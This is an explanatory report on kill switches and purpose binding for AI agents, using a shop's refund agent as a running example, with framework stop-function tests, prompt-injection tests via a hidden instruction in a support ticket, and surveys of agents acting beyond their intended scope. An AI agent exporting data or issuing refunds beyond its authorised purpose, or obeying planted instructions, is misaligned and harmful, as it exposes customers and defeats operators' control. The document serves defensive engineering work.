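# Kill Switches and Purpose Binding for Deployed AI Systems

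## What kill switches and purpose binding are

An AI kill switch is a control outside an AI system that halts the system or removes its ability to act. Purpose binding means that software checks the declared purpose of a piece of data, a permission or an AI system and blocks any other use. Both ideas are older than today's AI. Factory machines have long had emergency stops, and the privacy law principle of purpose limitation bars a company that collects personal data for one purpose from using it for an incompatible one.

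The two controls matter most for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools such as email, databases or payment services. An agent has side effects, which are changes it makes outside itself, such as a sent email or a completed payment. To make these changes, it needs credentials, which are the keys, passwords or tokens that let software use a service.

An online shop might use an AI agent for customer service. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own operations. The provider is the company that supplies the model, and in this case it also handles inference, which means running the trained model to produce outputs. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks it against the refund rules and instructs the payment service to return the money. It has one credential for the order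 database and another for the payment service, and it can send email. Later, the agent starts reading customer records one after another and emailing them to an outside address. An attacker may have hidden an instruction in a complaint, or the model may have misread a request for "all the details". In either case, the shop needs to stop the export.

### Stopping the agent

A kill switch for this agent would end its process, withdraw its credentials, or both, whatever the model was doing at the time. The control has to sit outside the agent, because a stop that works only when the agent reads a message and complies is only a request by the shop.

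*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from the Georgetown research centre CSET, describes a kill switch as a way to rapidly shut down the processes that an organisation believes are contributing to harm. It compares kill switches to the safety systems that halt processes at refineries and chemical plants under hazardous conditions. In the policy proposals it discusses, the term also covers restricting the harmful activity while the rest of the system keeps running. People often use the term even more broadly, for controls that do a different job.

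A pause is the control most similar to a kill switch, but it keeps the agent's state so that work can resume later. Agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent and passes on its tool calls, offer functions such as pause and cancel. A pause would hold back the next export but leave the database credential valid, and whoever resumed the agent might resume the export with it.

An approval step comes earlier and holds a chosen type of action, such as any refund above €200, until a person confirms it. The shop's staff were thinking about refunds when they listed the actions that need approval. If nobody added bulk exports to the list, the export never reaches the approval step.

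In a rollback, staff reverse the mistaken refunds, restore altered records or go back to an earlier version of the agent. Rollback can't undo a disclosure, such as customer records emailed to a stranger.

Catalogues of controls list kill switches separately from related controls. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* has separate entries for an agent kill switch, a human approval gate for sensitive actions, a rate and scope limiter, and lists of permitted tools. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2026), a survey report from a vendor of data-security products, separately scores a kill switch, a rollback process, human review, network isolation and a single point for revoking agents' access. Revoking access means withdrawing a credential or permission before it expires. Kiteworks also separates a kill switch from an automatic session timeout, which ends an agent's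 session on a schedule whether or not anything has gone wrong.

### Where a stop can act

CSET's scheme has three parts. The *intervention level* is the layer at which someone acts, anywhere from chips and buildings up to the software and communications links through which an AI system reaches the digital world. The *intervention owner* has technical control at that level and can carry out a shutdown order; this may be someone other than the developer. The *intervention action* is what the owner does, and at every level it can be surgical or blunt. On a network, an owner can block one address for a while or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, an owner can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Feldgoise and colleagues offer the levels as a rough map, and for the shop's agent the map comes down to six places:

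| Place | What a stop there does | Who can do it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Cuts off the shop's access to the model | Provider | Everything else the shop does with the model stops too |
| Agent process | Ends the program that runs the agent | Shop, or the company that hosts the agent | Credentials stay valid, and a second copy could use them |
| Credentials | Revokes the key to the order database | Shop, or the service that issued the key | The agent keeps running with its other keys |
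| Tools | Switches off the email function | Shop or tool vendor | Other agents that share the tool lose it |
| Network | Blocks traffic to the outside address | Shop's network staff or its internet provider | A block on one address fails if the agent uses another |
| Hardware | Disconnects the chips that run the model | Data-centre operator | Other customers on the same chips lose service |

According to Feldgoise and colleagues, a person who orders a shutdown has to find out where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. The shop can answer these questions easily. The export comes from one agent, revoking one database key would stop the reads, the shop's own security team can revoke it, and the team can check the database log for further reads. Emails already in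 the queue would still go out, so the team would also want to switch off the email function.

The answers get harder when the deployer does not know where the system is. Stopping an agent that has escaped its contained environment may require several broad interventions by several owners at once. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system built to evade them. Even in ordinary business, a shop that rents its agent may control none of the six places directly. According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, some companies already ask AI vendors for kill-switch-like capabilities in their contracts.

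Stopping a system at the hardware level may be among the slowest methods, though it looks like the most certain. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control. Officials would first have to locate the machines. On-site backup power could then keep them running, as it did at data centres in two recent events that cut their grid connection. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

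*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a way to stop AI chips without having to find them. Thousands of small security circuits are spread through each chip, and each works as a dead man's switch, enabling essential logic only if it has recently received authorisation. The circuit generates a unique number, which the chip's owner would probably pass to an authorising body, and that body uses a cryptographic key to approve further use. The chip stops by default when authorisation lapses because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. The proposal is for chips that have not yet been made, and it is far too coarse for a shop that needs to stop one misbehaving refund agent.

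### Holding the agent to its purpose

Purpose binding at the shop could limit the agent to records that belong to an open case. When the complaint about the kettle arrives, the ticketing software opens a case for that customer and that order. Each time the agent requests a record, a checking program outside the model compares the request with the open case. The request for the kettle order passes. The next customer's record belongs to no open case, so the database returns an error and the export fails at its second record.

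The agent could still email the kettle buyer's address to someone else, because it had a good reason to read that record. To prevent this, the shop would also have to bind the email tool, for instance by allowing mail only to the customer on the case. The check must also cover every path to the data, which security engineers call complete mediation. If a backup of the database were left unguarded, the agent could read customer records there without passing the check.

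Most companies already have a written policy that resembles purpose binding, such as "staff and systems use customer data only to handle that customer's request." The policy states a purpose but doesn't restrict access to the database. It helps afterwards, when somebody has to decide whether an export of data broke the rules.

Role-based permissions enforce access by role. Anyone or anything in the customer service role, for example, may read the orders table. The refund agent needs this permission for its proper work, but the same permission lets it read every order in the table. Cequence Security (2026), which has a commercial interest because it sells software for controlling agents, similarly argues that identity checks and assigned permissions don't establish what an agent is doing at a given moment. The point holds for the refund agent, whose identity is genuine and whose role is correct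 throughout the export.

The shop can also write "use customer records only for refunds" into the agent's prompt, and the model will usually follow that instruction. But the model processes it as text alongside everything else it reads, including the complaint in which an attacker may have planted a contrary order. Nothing outside the model enforces the instruction. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a study of the rules for companies that provide agents, accordingly assigns the task of minimising an agent's privileges to controls outside the generative model, and lists it among the cybersecurity challenges specific to agents.

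### Where a purpose can be fixed

Law is the most general place for purpose binding. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires the shop to specify why it collects customer data and to keep later uses compatible with that reason. A regulator could fine the shop for the export, probably months later.

A contract can be more specific, and it can prohibit uses that the law permits. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused a demand from the US Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) to accept "all lawful uses" in place of contract terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department declared Claude a supply chain risk in March and ordered its removal, and that a federal appeals court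 upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. The contract terms gave Anthropic grounds to refuse a customer, but they could not by themselves have blocked requests to the model.

A data label, or tag, stores the purpose with the data. The shop tags each address "delivery and returns", and software compares the tag with the purpose of each request. Data tends to lose its tags when it moves. In Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025), 61% of the organisations surveyed could not enforce tagging consistently across their channels, and 16% had only channel-specific controls, under which data loses its tags between systems.

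The narrowest place to bind a purpose is the permission. The shop issues the agent a credential that opens one order for one case and expires after ten minutes, instead of a standing key to the orders table. Labels and permissions of this kind are purpose binding in the strict sense. They enforce the purpose that laws and contracts declare.

### How the two controls divide the work

Purpose binding limits what an AI system can do, and a kill switch stops the system once it is running. Suppose the refund agent exports five records a second and the shop has only a kill switch. The agent will have exported 1,500 records if staff stop it after five minutes, and 54,000 if they take three hours. The switch works perfectly in both cases, but the loss depends on how quickly someone detects the export and decides to act. With purpose binding, the loss is at most one record, and the burst of refused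 requests gives staff a good warning.

Now suppose the agent exports nothing and instead approves every refund claim it receives, including hundreds of fraudulent ones. Each claim has an open case, a real order and a customer on file. Refunds are the agent's declared purpose, so purpose binding allows them all, and the shop needs the kill switch to stop the agent. A spending limit would also cap the losses, but only at a sum the shop had chosen in advance.

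### How common they are

The best-known figures come from Kiteworks, which surveyed 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders in the last quarter of 2025, nearly all of them at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Of their organisations, 63% lacked purpose binding and 60% lacked a kill switch. Fewer lacked continuous monitoring (42%) or a human in the loop (41%). Government respondents were worst off, with 90% lacking purpose binding and 76% lacking a kill switch.

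Kiteworks did not publish its questionnaire, and its results table lists only "Purpose binding" and "Kill switch" under the heading "Not In Place". Its stronger claims, that 63% "can't enforce purpose limitations on AI agents" and 60% "can't quickly terminate an agent that's misbehaving", are its own interpretation of those results. Every respondent had agents on its roadmap, but not necessarily in operation, and an organisation with no agents could truthfully report that it had no kill switch. Kiteworks also discloses that it used AI to analyse the data, and it sells products that fill the gaps it reports.

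Its follow-up survey of 459 respondents in the second quarter of 2026 found that 26% had purpose binding. The report gives two figures for kill switches, 30% and 21%. A note links the 30% to a "formal documented capability" to terminate agents on demand but doesn't explain the 21%. Kiteworks concludes that the gap widened between the surveys, but that is hard to support because the samples differ and only 64% of the second had deployed AI. If only those deployers had kill switches, 30% of the whole sample would be nearly half of them. It may be more informative that 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested their ability to terminate an agent.

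The other much-quoted survey asked what agents had done. The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran it for Cequence Security, which published the results in August 2026. *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes the 202 respondents as IT and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. TechInformed has the closest published version of the question and reports that 65% said an agent had acted outside its "intended scope or authorized access". Of the whole sample, 29% reported a measurable impact and 36% a near miss that someone caught.

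That wording combines two different failures. An agent that gets into a system it has no permission for has exceeded its authorised access. When the refund agent exports records that its role allows it to read, it stays within its access but leaves its intended scope. Ordinary permissions can catch the first failure but not the second, and the 65% figure does not separate them. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a somewhat lower figure, 53%, from a survey that asked more narrowly about agents exceeding their intended permissions. Another security vendor, Zenity, commissioned that survey.

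EMA's other survey results suggest why agents act out of scope so easily. While 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% gave new agents just the access their task required, and 34% checked authorisation when an agent attempted an action. "The gap is between what's written down and what's enforced," EMA's Christopher Steffen told Infosecurity Magazine, in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. About 32% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while about 55% needed hours and manual work. For the shop, that delay would mean losing 54,000 records instead of 1,500.

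## Pause and cancel functions in six agent frameworks

The easiest way for the shop to stop its refund agent is to use the agent framework's built-in functions for approval pauses, cancellation and time limits. In July 2026, the developer of SoundGate, a program that controls agents' side effects, tested whether these functions hold back side effects in six widely used frameworks. Each framework failed at least one test.

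Five of the frameworks are for Python: LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The sixth, LangGraph.js, is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. They schedule an agent's work in different ways. LangGraph runs it as a graph of small units called nodes, LlamaIndex Workflows reacts to events, Microsoft's framework passes messages between components, and the OpenAI Agents SDK runs the tool calls a model requests in a single turn. A fault in all of these is unlikely to be one company's programming mistake.

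### What people expect of a stop

The tests covered four things that an operator would expect:

- During a pause for approval, the run has no side effects.
- An action that a person rejects never happens.
- Resuming a run doesn't repeat work that it has already done.
- After a cancellation or a timeout, no further side effects land.

SoundGate's developer took these expectations from the functions' names and documentation, which mostly imply them rather than state them. LangChain, the company that makes LangGraph, describes LangGraph's interrupt function as a way to "pause graph execution" and lists approval of a critical action among its most common uses. A shop could reasonably take that to mean the whole agent stops and waits.

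### How the tests worked

The test programs contained no AI model. Each gave a framework a fixed plan, such as asking for approval on one branch and performing an action on another, so a failure could only come from the framework. The test tools wrote an entry in a log instead of sending real emails. The developer defined each violation before the run. In the cancellation test, a framework failed if the entry for the action appeared after the calling program had received notice of the cancellation. Every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

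In the results below, a blocking tool is one that the framework can't interrupt once it has started.

| Framework | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats work on resume | Acts after a cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a blocking tool | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, with a blocking tool | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, with a blocking tool | Yes |
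| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, with a blocking tool | No |
| CrewAI | No approval gate to test | Not tested | Yes, with a blocking tool | Reports the timeout only after the action |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Actions during an approval pause

Suppose a customer wants a €300 refund for a broken coffee machine, and the shop requires approval for refunds above €200. The agent plans to issue the refund and, in the same step, email the customer to say that the money is on its way.

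1. The framework starts both actions at once, on separate branches.
2. The refund branch reaches the approval request and stops.
3. The email branch has no approval request, so it sends the email.
4. The framework returns control to the shop's software, which shows the approval request to a member of staff.
5. The member of staff rejects the refund, but the customer already has the email.

SoundGate's developer calls this a sibling leak because the email and the refund are sibling branches of one step. It occurred in all five frameworks that have an approval gate. CrewAI is not counted because the human-input function in the tested release prompts for feedback only after a tool has run.

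Staff can't prevent the leak by answering faster, because the email goes out before they see the approval request. The developer tried pauses from zero to two seconds in LangGraph, and the action went ahead in 20 out of 20 runs at every pause length. In a separate demonstration that used a real web request instead of a log entry, the web request arrived about half a second before the scripted rejection.

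A further test on 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows showed which actions still run during a pause. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran. None of the 363 actions after the request on its own branch ran, nor did any of the 331 actions due in a later step on other branches. The €300 refund is therefore safe as long as the approval request comes directly before it. The shop could protect the email too by making the agent send it after the refund on the same branch.

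It is debatable whether the framework is at fault here, since the shop never asked for approval of emails. Most work on parallel branches should continue during a pause, and SoundGate's developer agrees. For example, there is no reason to stop the agent from looking up another order while it waits. But the framework cannot detect that this email makes sense only if someone approves the refund.

### Work repeated on resume

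Suppose a single node in the agent orders a replacement kettle and then asks for approval to refund the delivery charge. LangGraph orders the kettle, saves its state and waits. When a member of staff approves the refund, LangGraph runs the node again from the beginning, not from the line where it stopped, so it orders a second kettle before continuing past the approval request.

LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK avoid this by saving completed work and reusing it on resume.

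LangChain says that code before the interrupt will run again on resume. It tells developers to make earlier side effects idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same result as doing them once. Setting an order's status to "refund pending" is idempotent, but ordering a kettle isn't. Developers can also put the side effect after the approval request or in its own node. LangChain's *Durable execution* also suggests wrapping the side effect in a "task", whose saved result LangGraph retrieves on resume. A reply in the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* confirms that the restart is intentional and that code inside a node has no supported way to detect a second run.

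Crashes can also cause unintended repeats of completed work. LangChain says LangGraph's "sync" mode writes every checkpoint (a saved copy of the run's state) before the next step starts. SoundGate's developer reported that a crash during the save could still make LangGraph repeat a completed node, along with its side effects. A crash at the same point caused a repeat on one machine but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the duplicated effect, and LangGraph's maintainers and users have proposed three fixes.

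### Actions after a cancellation

Staff might press cancel while the refund tool is still checking the order. Tools like this often run on a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the same program. The cancellation ends the part of the program waiting for the thread, and the shop's screen shows the run as cancelled, but the thread finishes its check and pays the refund. This happened in all five Python frameworks.

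A developer can instead write the tool as asynchronous code, which returns control to the framework whenever it waits. LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK cancelled such tools cleanly. LangGraph.js didn't, because JavaScript can't interrupt this kind of task after it starts. Whether the cancel button works therefore depends on the programming language and how the developer wrote the tool, which the person pressing the button can't see.

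Cancellation limits the damage to calls that were already running. If the refund agent were exporting customer records by email, cancelling it would stop the export after perhaps one more email. But if the running call is a single large payment, the entire amount can be lost after the cancellation.

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the stop functions of newer framework releases and found the same weakness. The OpenAI Agents SDK still doesn't interrupt blocking tools, and cancelling a LangGraph run stops its worker but may leave a tool call running if it has already started. The paper also covers the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, under which the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Work that the agent has already handed to another service may continue whatever the framework does.

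Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, proposes that no new tool call or model request should start after a stop. The rule does not specify what happens to calls already running. Joshi's own agent program, Crewroom, passed a scripted test of the rule but failed the broader checklist item on stopping. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes an agent framework outside the six in which the operator chooses whether to cancel immediately, after the model finishes its reply, or after the current tool calls finish. Waiting for the tool calls lets the operator know which actions took place, but it may also let through an action the operator wanted to prevent.

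Cancelling one agent in a team can leave the others working from its mistakes. In a smart-home experiment by Zhan and colleagues, a household assistant read a faulty schedule from a planning agent. Blocking the schedule afterwards still let through 13 wrong lamp commands per run. Stopping the planner's whole team prevented the commands but also shut down the assistant.

### Actions after a timeout

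Time limits fail in much the same way as cancellations. In LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and LangGraph.js, the deadline passed, the calling program received a timeout error, and the tool finished its work anyway. The tested releases of the first two had no time limit for a whole run, so SoundGate's developer set one in the surrounding program.

A late action is especially risky after a timeout, because programs often respond to a timeout error by trying again. If the first attempt to issue a refund succeeded, for example, trying again refunds the customer twice.

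CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished and its action had taken effect, so the calling program had to wait past its deadline. The OpenAI Agents SDK sensibly refuses to set a time limit on a blocking tool when the developer sets up the agent. The developer then learns about the problem before the agent runs.

Switching to sturdier software solves only part of this problem. SoundGate's developer ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine for long-running processes that have to survive crashes. Temporal didn't repeat completed work when a process resumed, but actions on parallel branches still ran while one branch waited for approval. Late actions also took effect after timeouts, and after cancellations unless the tool regularly checked in with Temporal. Temporal's documentation describes its cancellations and timeouts this way, and it doesn't imply that a wait on one branch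 pauses the others.

### How often the sibling leak happens

The leak can occur only when a model puts a sensitive action and another tool call in the same turn. SoundGate's developer wrote ten tasks that gave models the opportunity to do this, and ran each task 100 times with each of five models. GPT-4o did it in 14% of the runs in which it called the sensitive tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in 4%. The rates varied widely between tasks, and GPT-4o's was 75% on one cleanup task.

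The developer then tested four models on the real LangGraph software, using three tasks likely to trigger the leak. Actions went ahead during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. The leak occurred every time a model produced the triggering plan.

The 215 leaks depended on how the test software arranged the workflows. The models' plans combined one sensitive action with harmless lookups, and the software put the approval request and the sensitive action on parallel branches. If the approval request had come directly before the sensitive action, LangGraph would have held that action and run only the lookups. It held all 363 sensitive actions placed that way in the random workflows. The leaks show what happens in an application with the parallel layout, but they don't measure how many applications use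 it.

There is also good evidence that the triggering plan is rare in ordinary work. The developer ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, an independent benchmark of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. In the 71 turns that contained a sensitive action, neither model combined that action with a harmless lookup. Claude never made two changes in the same turn, but GPT-4o did in 9 of its 52 turns with a sensitive action. The developer therefore describes the fault as latent in everyday use.

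However, that depends on the task. When the developer gave GPT-4o jobs that clearly called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying colleagues, it requested both in the same turn in all 500 runs. Such jobs are fairly common in customer service. On τ-bench, 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two changes.

An attacker can also create the right conditions. The developer gave four models a support ticket containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund, and ran each model 100 times. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In the same test layout, all 121 refunds went ahead before anyone could reject them.

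Most of the high figures come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Newer models may plan differently, which could raise or lower the figures. The frameworks would execute a triggering plan the same way regardless of which model wrote it.

### Public reports and fixes

SoundGate's developer also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and counted 13 incidents of users running into these faults. Six involved repeated work, five involved approval requests on parallel branches, and two involved cancellation. In one cancellation case, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its user had cancelled it or it had timed out. The 13 reports come from only three trackers (LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex) and can't be used to show how common the faults are.

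The five reports about parallel branches describe the framework mixing up or losing track of simultaneous approval requests. None describes an action that went ahead while someone was deciding. Users may have missed such actions or blamed the tool for them, but the evidence that they occur comes from the developer's own tests.

LangGraph's maintainers have fixed parts of the problem. They merged a partial fix for single approval requests, and three bugs involving parallel requests were closed in January 2026. A broader request for LangGraph to track each approval separately was still open at the time of the tests. LangChain's documentation now explains how to answer several approval requests together, but it doesn't warn that a side effect on a parallel branch can still occur during the pause.

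The advice on stopping a run outright is less settled. In the LangChain forum thread *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, one respondent warned that cancelling in the middle of a node risks losing unfinished work, and knew of no official function for a hard stop. However, Zhan and colleagues list a cancel function for LangGraph 1.2.16, which can also cancel runs in bulk.

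The CrewAI release that Zhan and colleagues reviewed has a hook that runs before each tool call, so a developer can now add a check before the action as well as after it. However, some errors in the hook let the call go ahead, and CrewAI still has no stop or cancel function of its own.

### A gate outside the framework

SoundGate moves the decision out of the framework. It runs as a separate program, and every tool must ask it for permission immediately before acting. The shop adds a wrapper of about 22 lines of Python and routes each tool's side effects through it. The wrapper sends SoundGate the identifier of the run and a key that names the action, such as "refund for order 4471". SoundGate then goes through a fixed series of checks:

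1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action in the same run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action, and the tool goes ahead.

LangGraph would still run the kettle-order node twice, but SoundGate would refuse the second order because it has the same key as the first. A worker thread that survived a cancellation would finish checking the order, but SoundGate would refuse its request to pay the refund. SoundGate would hold the email about the €300 refund only if the shop had marked that kind of email as needing approval, because it can't detect that the email depends on the refund.

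SoundGate blocked every fault that the developer had measured in the six frameworks, and the plans that had caused 215 leaks caused none with it in place. It also added little delay. In 20 τ-bench shop tasks, permission for a write took a median of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 3.3, while a typical task took more than half a minute. SoundGate allowed all 20 legitimate writes. Eight of the 20 tasks had different results with and without SoundGate, three of them in its favour. The developer attributes this to randomness in the models. That is plausible because SoundGate refused nothing in these tasks, but 20 tasks are too few to measure a small effect on success.

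tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, similarly recommends that each tool prepare its action, then check that it still has authorisation before committing. The system built by Zhan and colleagues rechecks each registered action at the moment of execution. It uses the same software lock for these checks and for stop commands, so a stop can't arrive unnoticed between the check and the action.

### What the proofs cover

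SoundGate's developer used formal verification to prove mathematically that the program's logic will never release a held action before approval, release a rejected action, release the same action twice in one run, or release anything from a cancelled run.

One proof covers requests that arrive one after another. For simultaneous requests, a model checker checked every possible order of events for a small number of runs and actions, about 75 million distinct states in the largest case, and found no violation. A further proof extends the result to any number of runs and actions.

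All of this applies to a mathematical model of SoundGate's core. To check that the actual program matches the model, the developer ran 12 million operations on both and found no difference. This is strong testing, but it isn't a proof about the program itself. The work also exposed two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice.

### Complete mediation

The proofs also assume complete mediation, which here means that every side effect passes through the gate. If the shop wraps its refund and email tools but forgets the tool that issues gift vouchers, the agent can keep issuing vouchers during a pause or after a cancellation, because SoundGate never receives those requests. In a large company, finding every tool that can change something is probably harder than writing the wrappers.

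The developer offers a program that searches the code for unwrapped tools, but it misses tools that the software selects while running and tools inside other companies' code. A stronger method is to have Linux block a tool's network connections to anything except the gate. The forgotten voucher tool would then fail with an error the first time the agent used it, and the shop would discover the omission. Files and shared memory need separate restrictions, because a tool can, without using the network, write a file that another program acts on.

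Even with complete mediation, SoundGate can't recall an action it has already released. If staff press cancel after the payment service has received the refund request, the refund will probably go through. Some actions have several stages, such as reserving money on a card and then collecting it. The shop has to put each stage through the gate separately, and rejecting the second stage doesn't undo the first.

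If SoundGate fails, the wrappers block every action until it is running again. This makes an outage disruptive, but it also lets the shop halt all its wrapped tools at once by shutting SoundGate down. An unwrapped tool would keep working for as long as its credentials remained valid.

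## Kill switch products that cut off an agent's access

A company can also stop an agent by cutting off something it needs, and the best-known commercial kill switches cut off its access to the model. At each step, the refund agent's program sends the model a record of the case so far, and the model's reply contains the next action. Without a reply, the program has no action to carry out.

The shop can send this traffic through a gateway, a relay between its agents and the models they use. The gateway can block one agent's requests without help from the agent, its framework or the model's provider. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting business systems, and the security company CrowdStrike each offer a kill switch that works at the gateway.

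### MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch

MuleSoft's documentation and its product announcement describe the same switch differently, and the announcement promises more. In the documentation, MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the customer adds two policies to each "model proxy", a point on the gateway that passes requests to a model. One policy looks for trouble and the other blocks agents. For the refund agent they would work like this:

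1. The agent attaches a signed token containing its identifier to each model request.
2. The detection policy finds customer records in the requests and flags the agent for a possible leak of personal data.
3. A member of staff reviews the agent's history and either clears the flag or quarantines the agent.
4. After a quarantine, the blocking policy refuses every model request that carries the agent's identifier.

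Staff can restore access later, and an audit log records who took each action.

Someone with the right permissions on MuleSoft's platform has to quarantine an agent manually. MuleSoft says the quarantine acts "instantly" but gives no measured time. The wait for a person to act is likely to be much longer anyway. By default, the detection policy waits an hour before it sends another alert about the same agent and the same problem, so a missed alert could leave the agent running for another hour. The example in MuleSoft's announcement is an agent that goes wrong on a Saturday afternoon, when there may be nobody watching.

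The switch works only on gateways that customers run themselves, and only at model proxies where they have installed the blocking policy. If a customer protects one proxy but not another, a quarantined agent with access to both can keep sending requests through the second. Without at least one rule, the detection policy forwards every request and detects nothing.

In the announcement, MuleSoft claims that staff can stop a single request, a session, one running copy of an agent or a customer's entire account. It also claims that a quarantine blocks every model proxy at the same time and that neighbouring agents will refuse the quarantined agent's requests. The documentation covers only how to block an agent by its identity, at proxies that have the policy. Customers should test the other functions before relying on them. MuleSoft recommends practising a stop and a restore on an agent that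 is not in live use.

### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, its product for securing AI agents. According to the press release quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), defenders can use it to stop an agent where it runs, keep it from relaunching and cut off its network access. In its autumn release notes, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that the switch "terminates malicious agents in real time" through the Falcon sensor, the company's monitoring software on customers' computers. But CrowdStrike cautions that the same page may describe unreleased features.

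The version available at launch apparently did much less. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that it blocked an agent's access to models through CrowdStrike's gateway or another company's. CrowdStrike planned to let the switch also end the agent's program on a computer but gave no date. CrowdStrike's product page, *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate*, also describes only a block at the gateway, as does the summary of the launch post, in which CrowdStrike (2026) calls the switch a foundation for coordinated containment.

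It is less clear whether the block can target a single agent. The product page mentions cutting off "designated AI models and providers" and lists blocking by type of agent as "coming soon". Until that feature is available, the shop might have to cut off a model for every agent that reaches it through the gateway. EconoTimes, however, describes the switch as blocking an individual agent's access.

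Subin (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* that an authorised administrator has to trigger CrowdStrike's switch, and that a person must also decide to reinstate the agent. CrowdStrike calls the block rapid but, like MuleSoft, doesn't say how long it takes.

Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button" in comments that Slashdot reproduces. Kaushik added that its value depends partly on which systems it covers and whether an attacker has also compromised the security software. The switch has little track record. Before the launch, CrowdStrike's Shipley told SiliconANGLE that the company had no kill switch for rogue agents, at least in the form customers might expect.

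### Stops in other products

Some switches can act without a person. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes one that detects triggers that repeatedly start an agent on the same record. To avoid usage charges for pointless work, it sends alerts and can disable a trigger once the repeats pass a threshold. Automatic action is fairly safe here because software can count repeats easily. It would be riskier for a suspected data leak, because an agent that reads many customer records may be doing its job.

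*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products as of the end of 2025. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five worked mainly through a browser or computer, and thirteen were business platforms for automating work. The index recorded 45 pieces of information about each product, including any emergency stops, approval requirements and monitoring.

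The Index is based on public information and correspondence with developers, not on product tests. An emergency stop listed in the Index is therefore one that a developer has documented, and it may be slow or leave work running. "None found" means that the researchers found no public information about a feature, whereas "None" means they confirmed that the feature does not exist.

The Index found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments when asked to correct their entries. A company choosing an agent will often have to ask the vendor how to stop it, and then test that method.

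### Revoking a credential

Blocking the model leaves the agent's program and credentials in place. Suppose the model has already written a script that reads every order and emails the results to an outside address. The script needs no more replies from the model, so it keeps running after the gateway blocks the agent. To stop it, the shop has to end its process or revoke the credential it uses to read the orders. The agent might also be able to reach a model without the gateway, for example with a key for another provider.

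Revocation involves the service that issues the credential and the service that checks it, and these are often separate:

1. The shop's identity service, which manages logins and permissions, issues the agent an access token. The token states who the agent is, what it may do and when the token expires. The identity service signs it so that others can detect a forgery.
2. The agent attaches the token to each request for an order.
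3. The order service checks the token. It can ask the identity service whether the token is still valid, or it can check the signature and the expiry time itself.
4. Staff revoke the token, and the identity service marks it as invalid.
5. An order service that asks the identity service every time refuses the next request. One that checks tokens locally may keep accepting this one until it expires.

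The local check doesn't detect revocation because revoking a token doesn't change it. The signature is still genuine and the expiry time hasn't passed. Local checks are popular anyway because they are fast and keep working when the identity service is down.

If the script makes two calls a second and its token has an hour left, it can make 7,200 more calls after staff revoke the token. With a ten-minute token, it could make at most 1,200. But agents would have to renew ten-minute tokens six times as often as hourly ones, and an outage of the identity service would lock out every agent within ten minutes.

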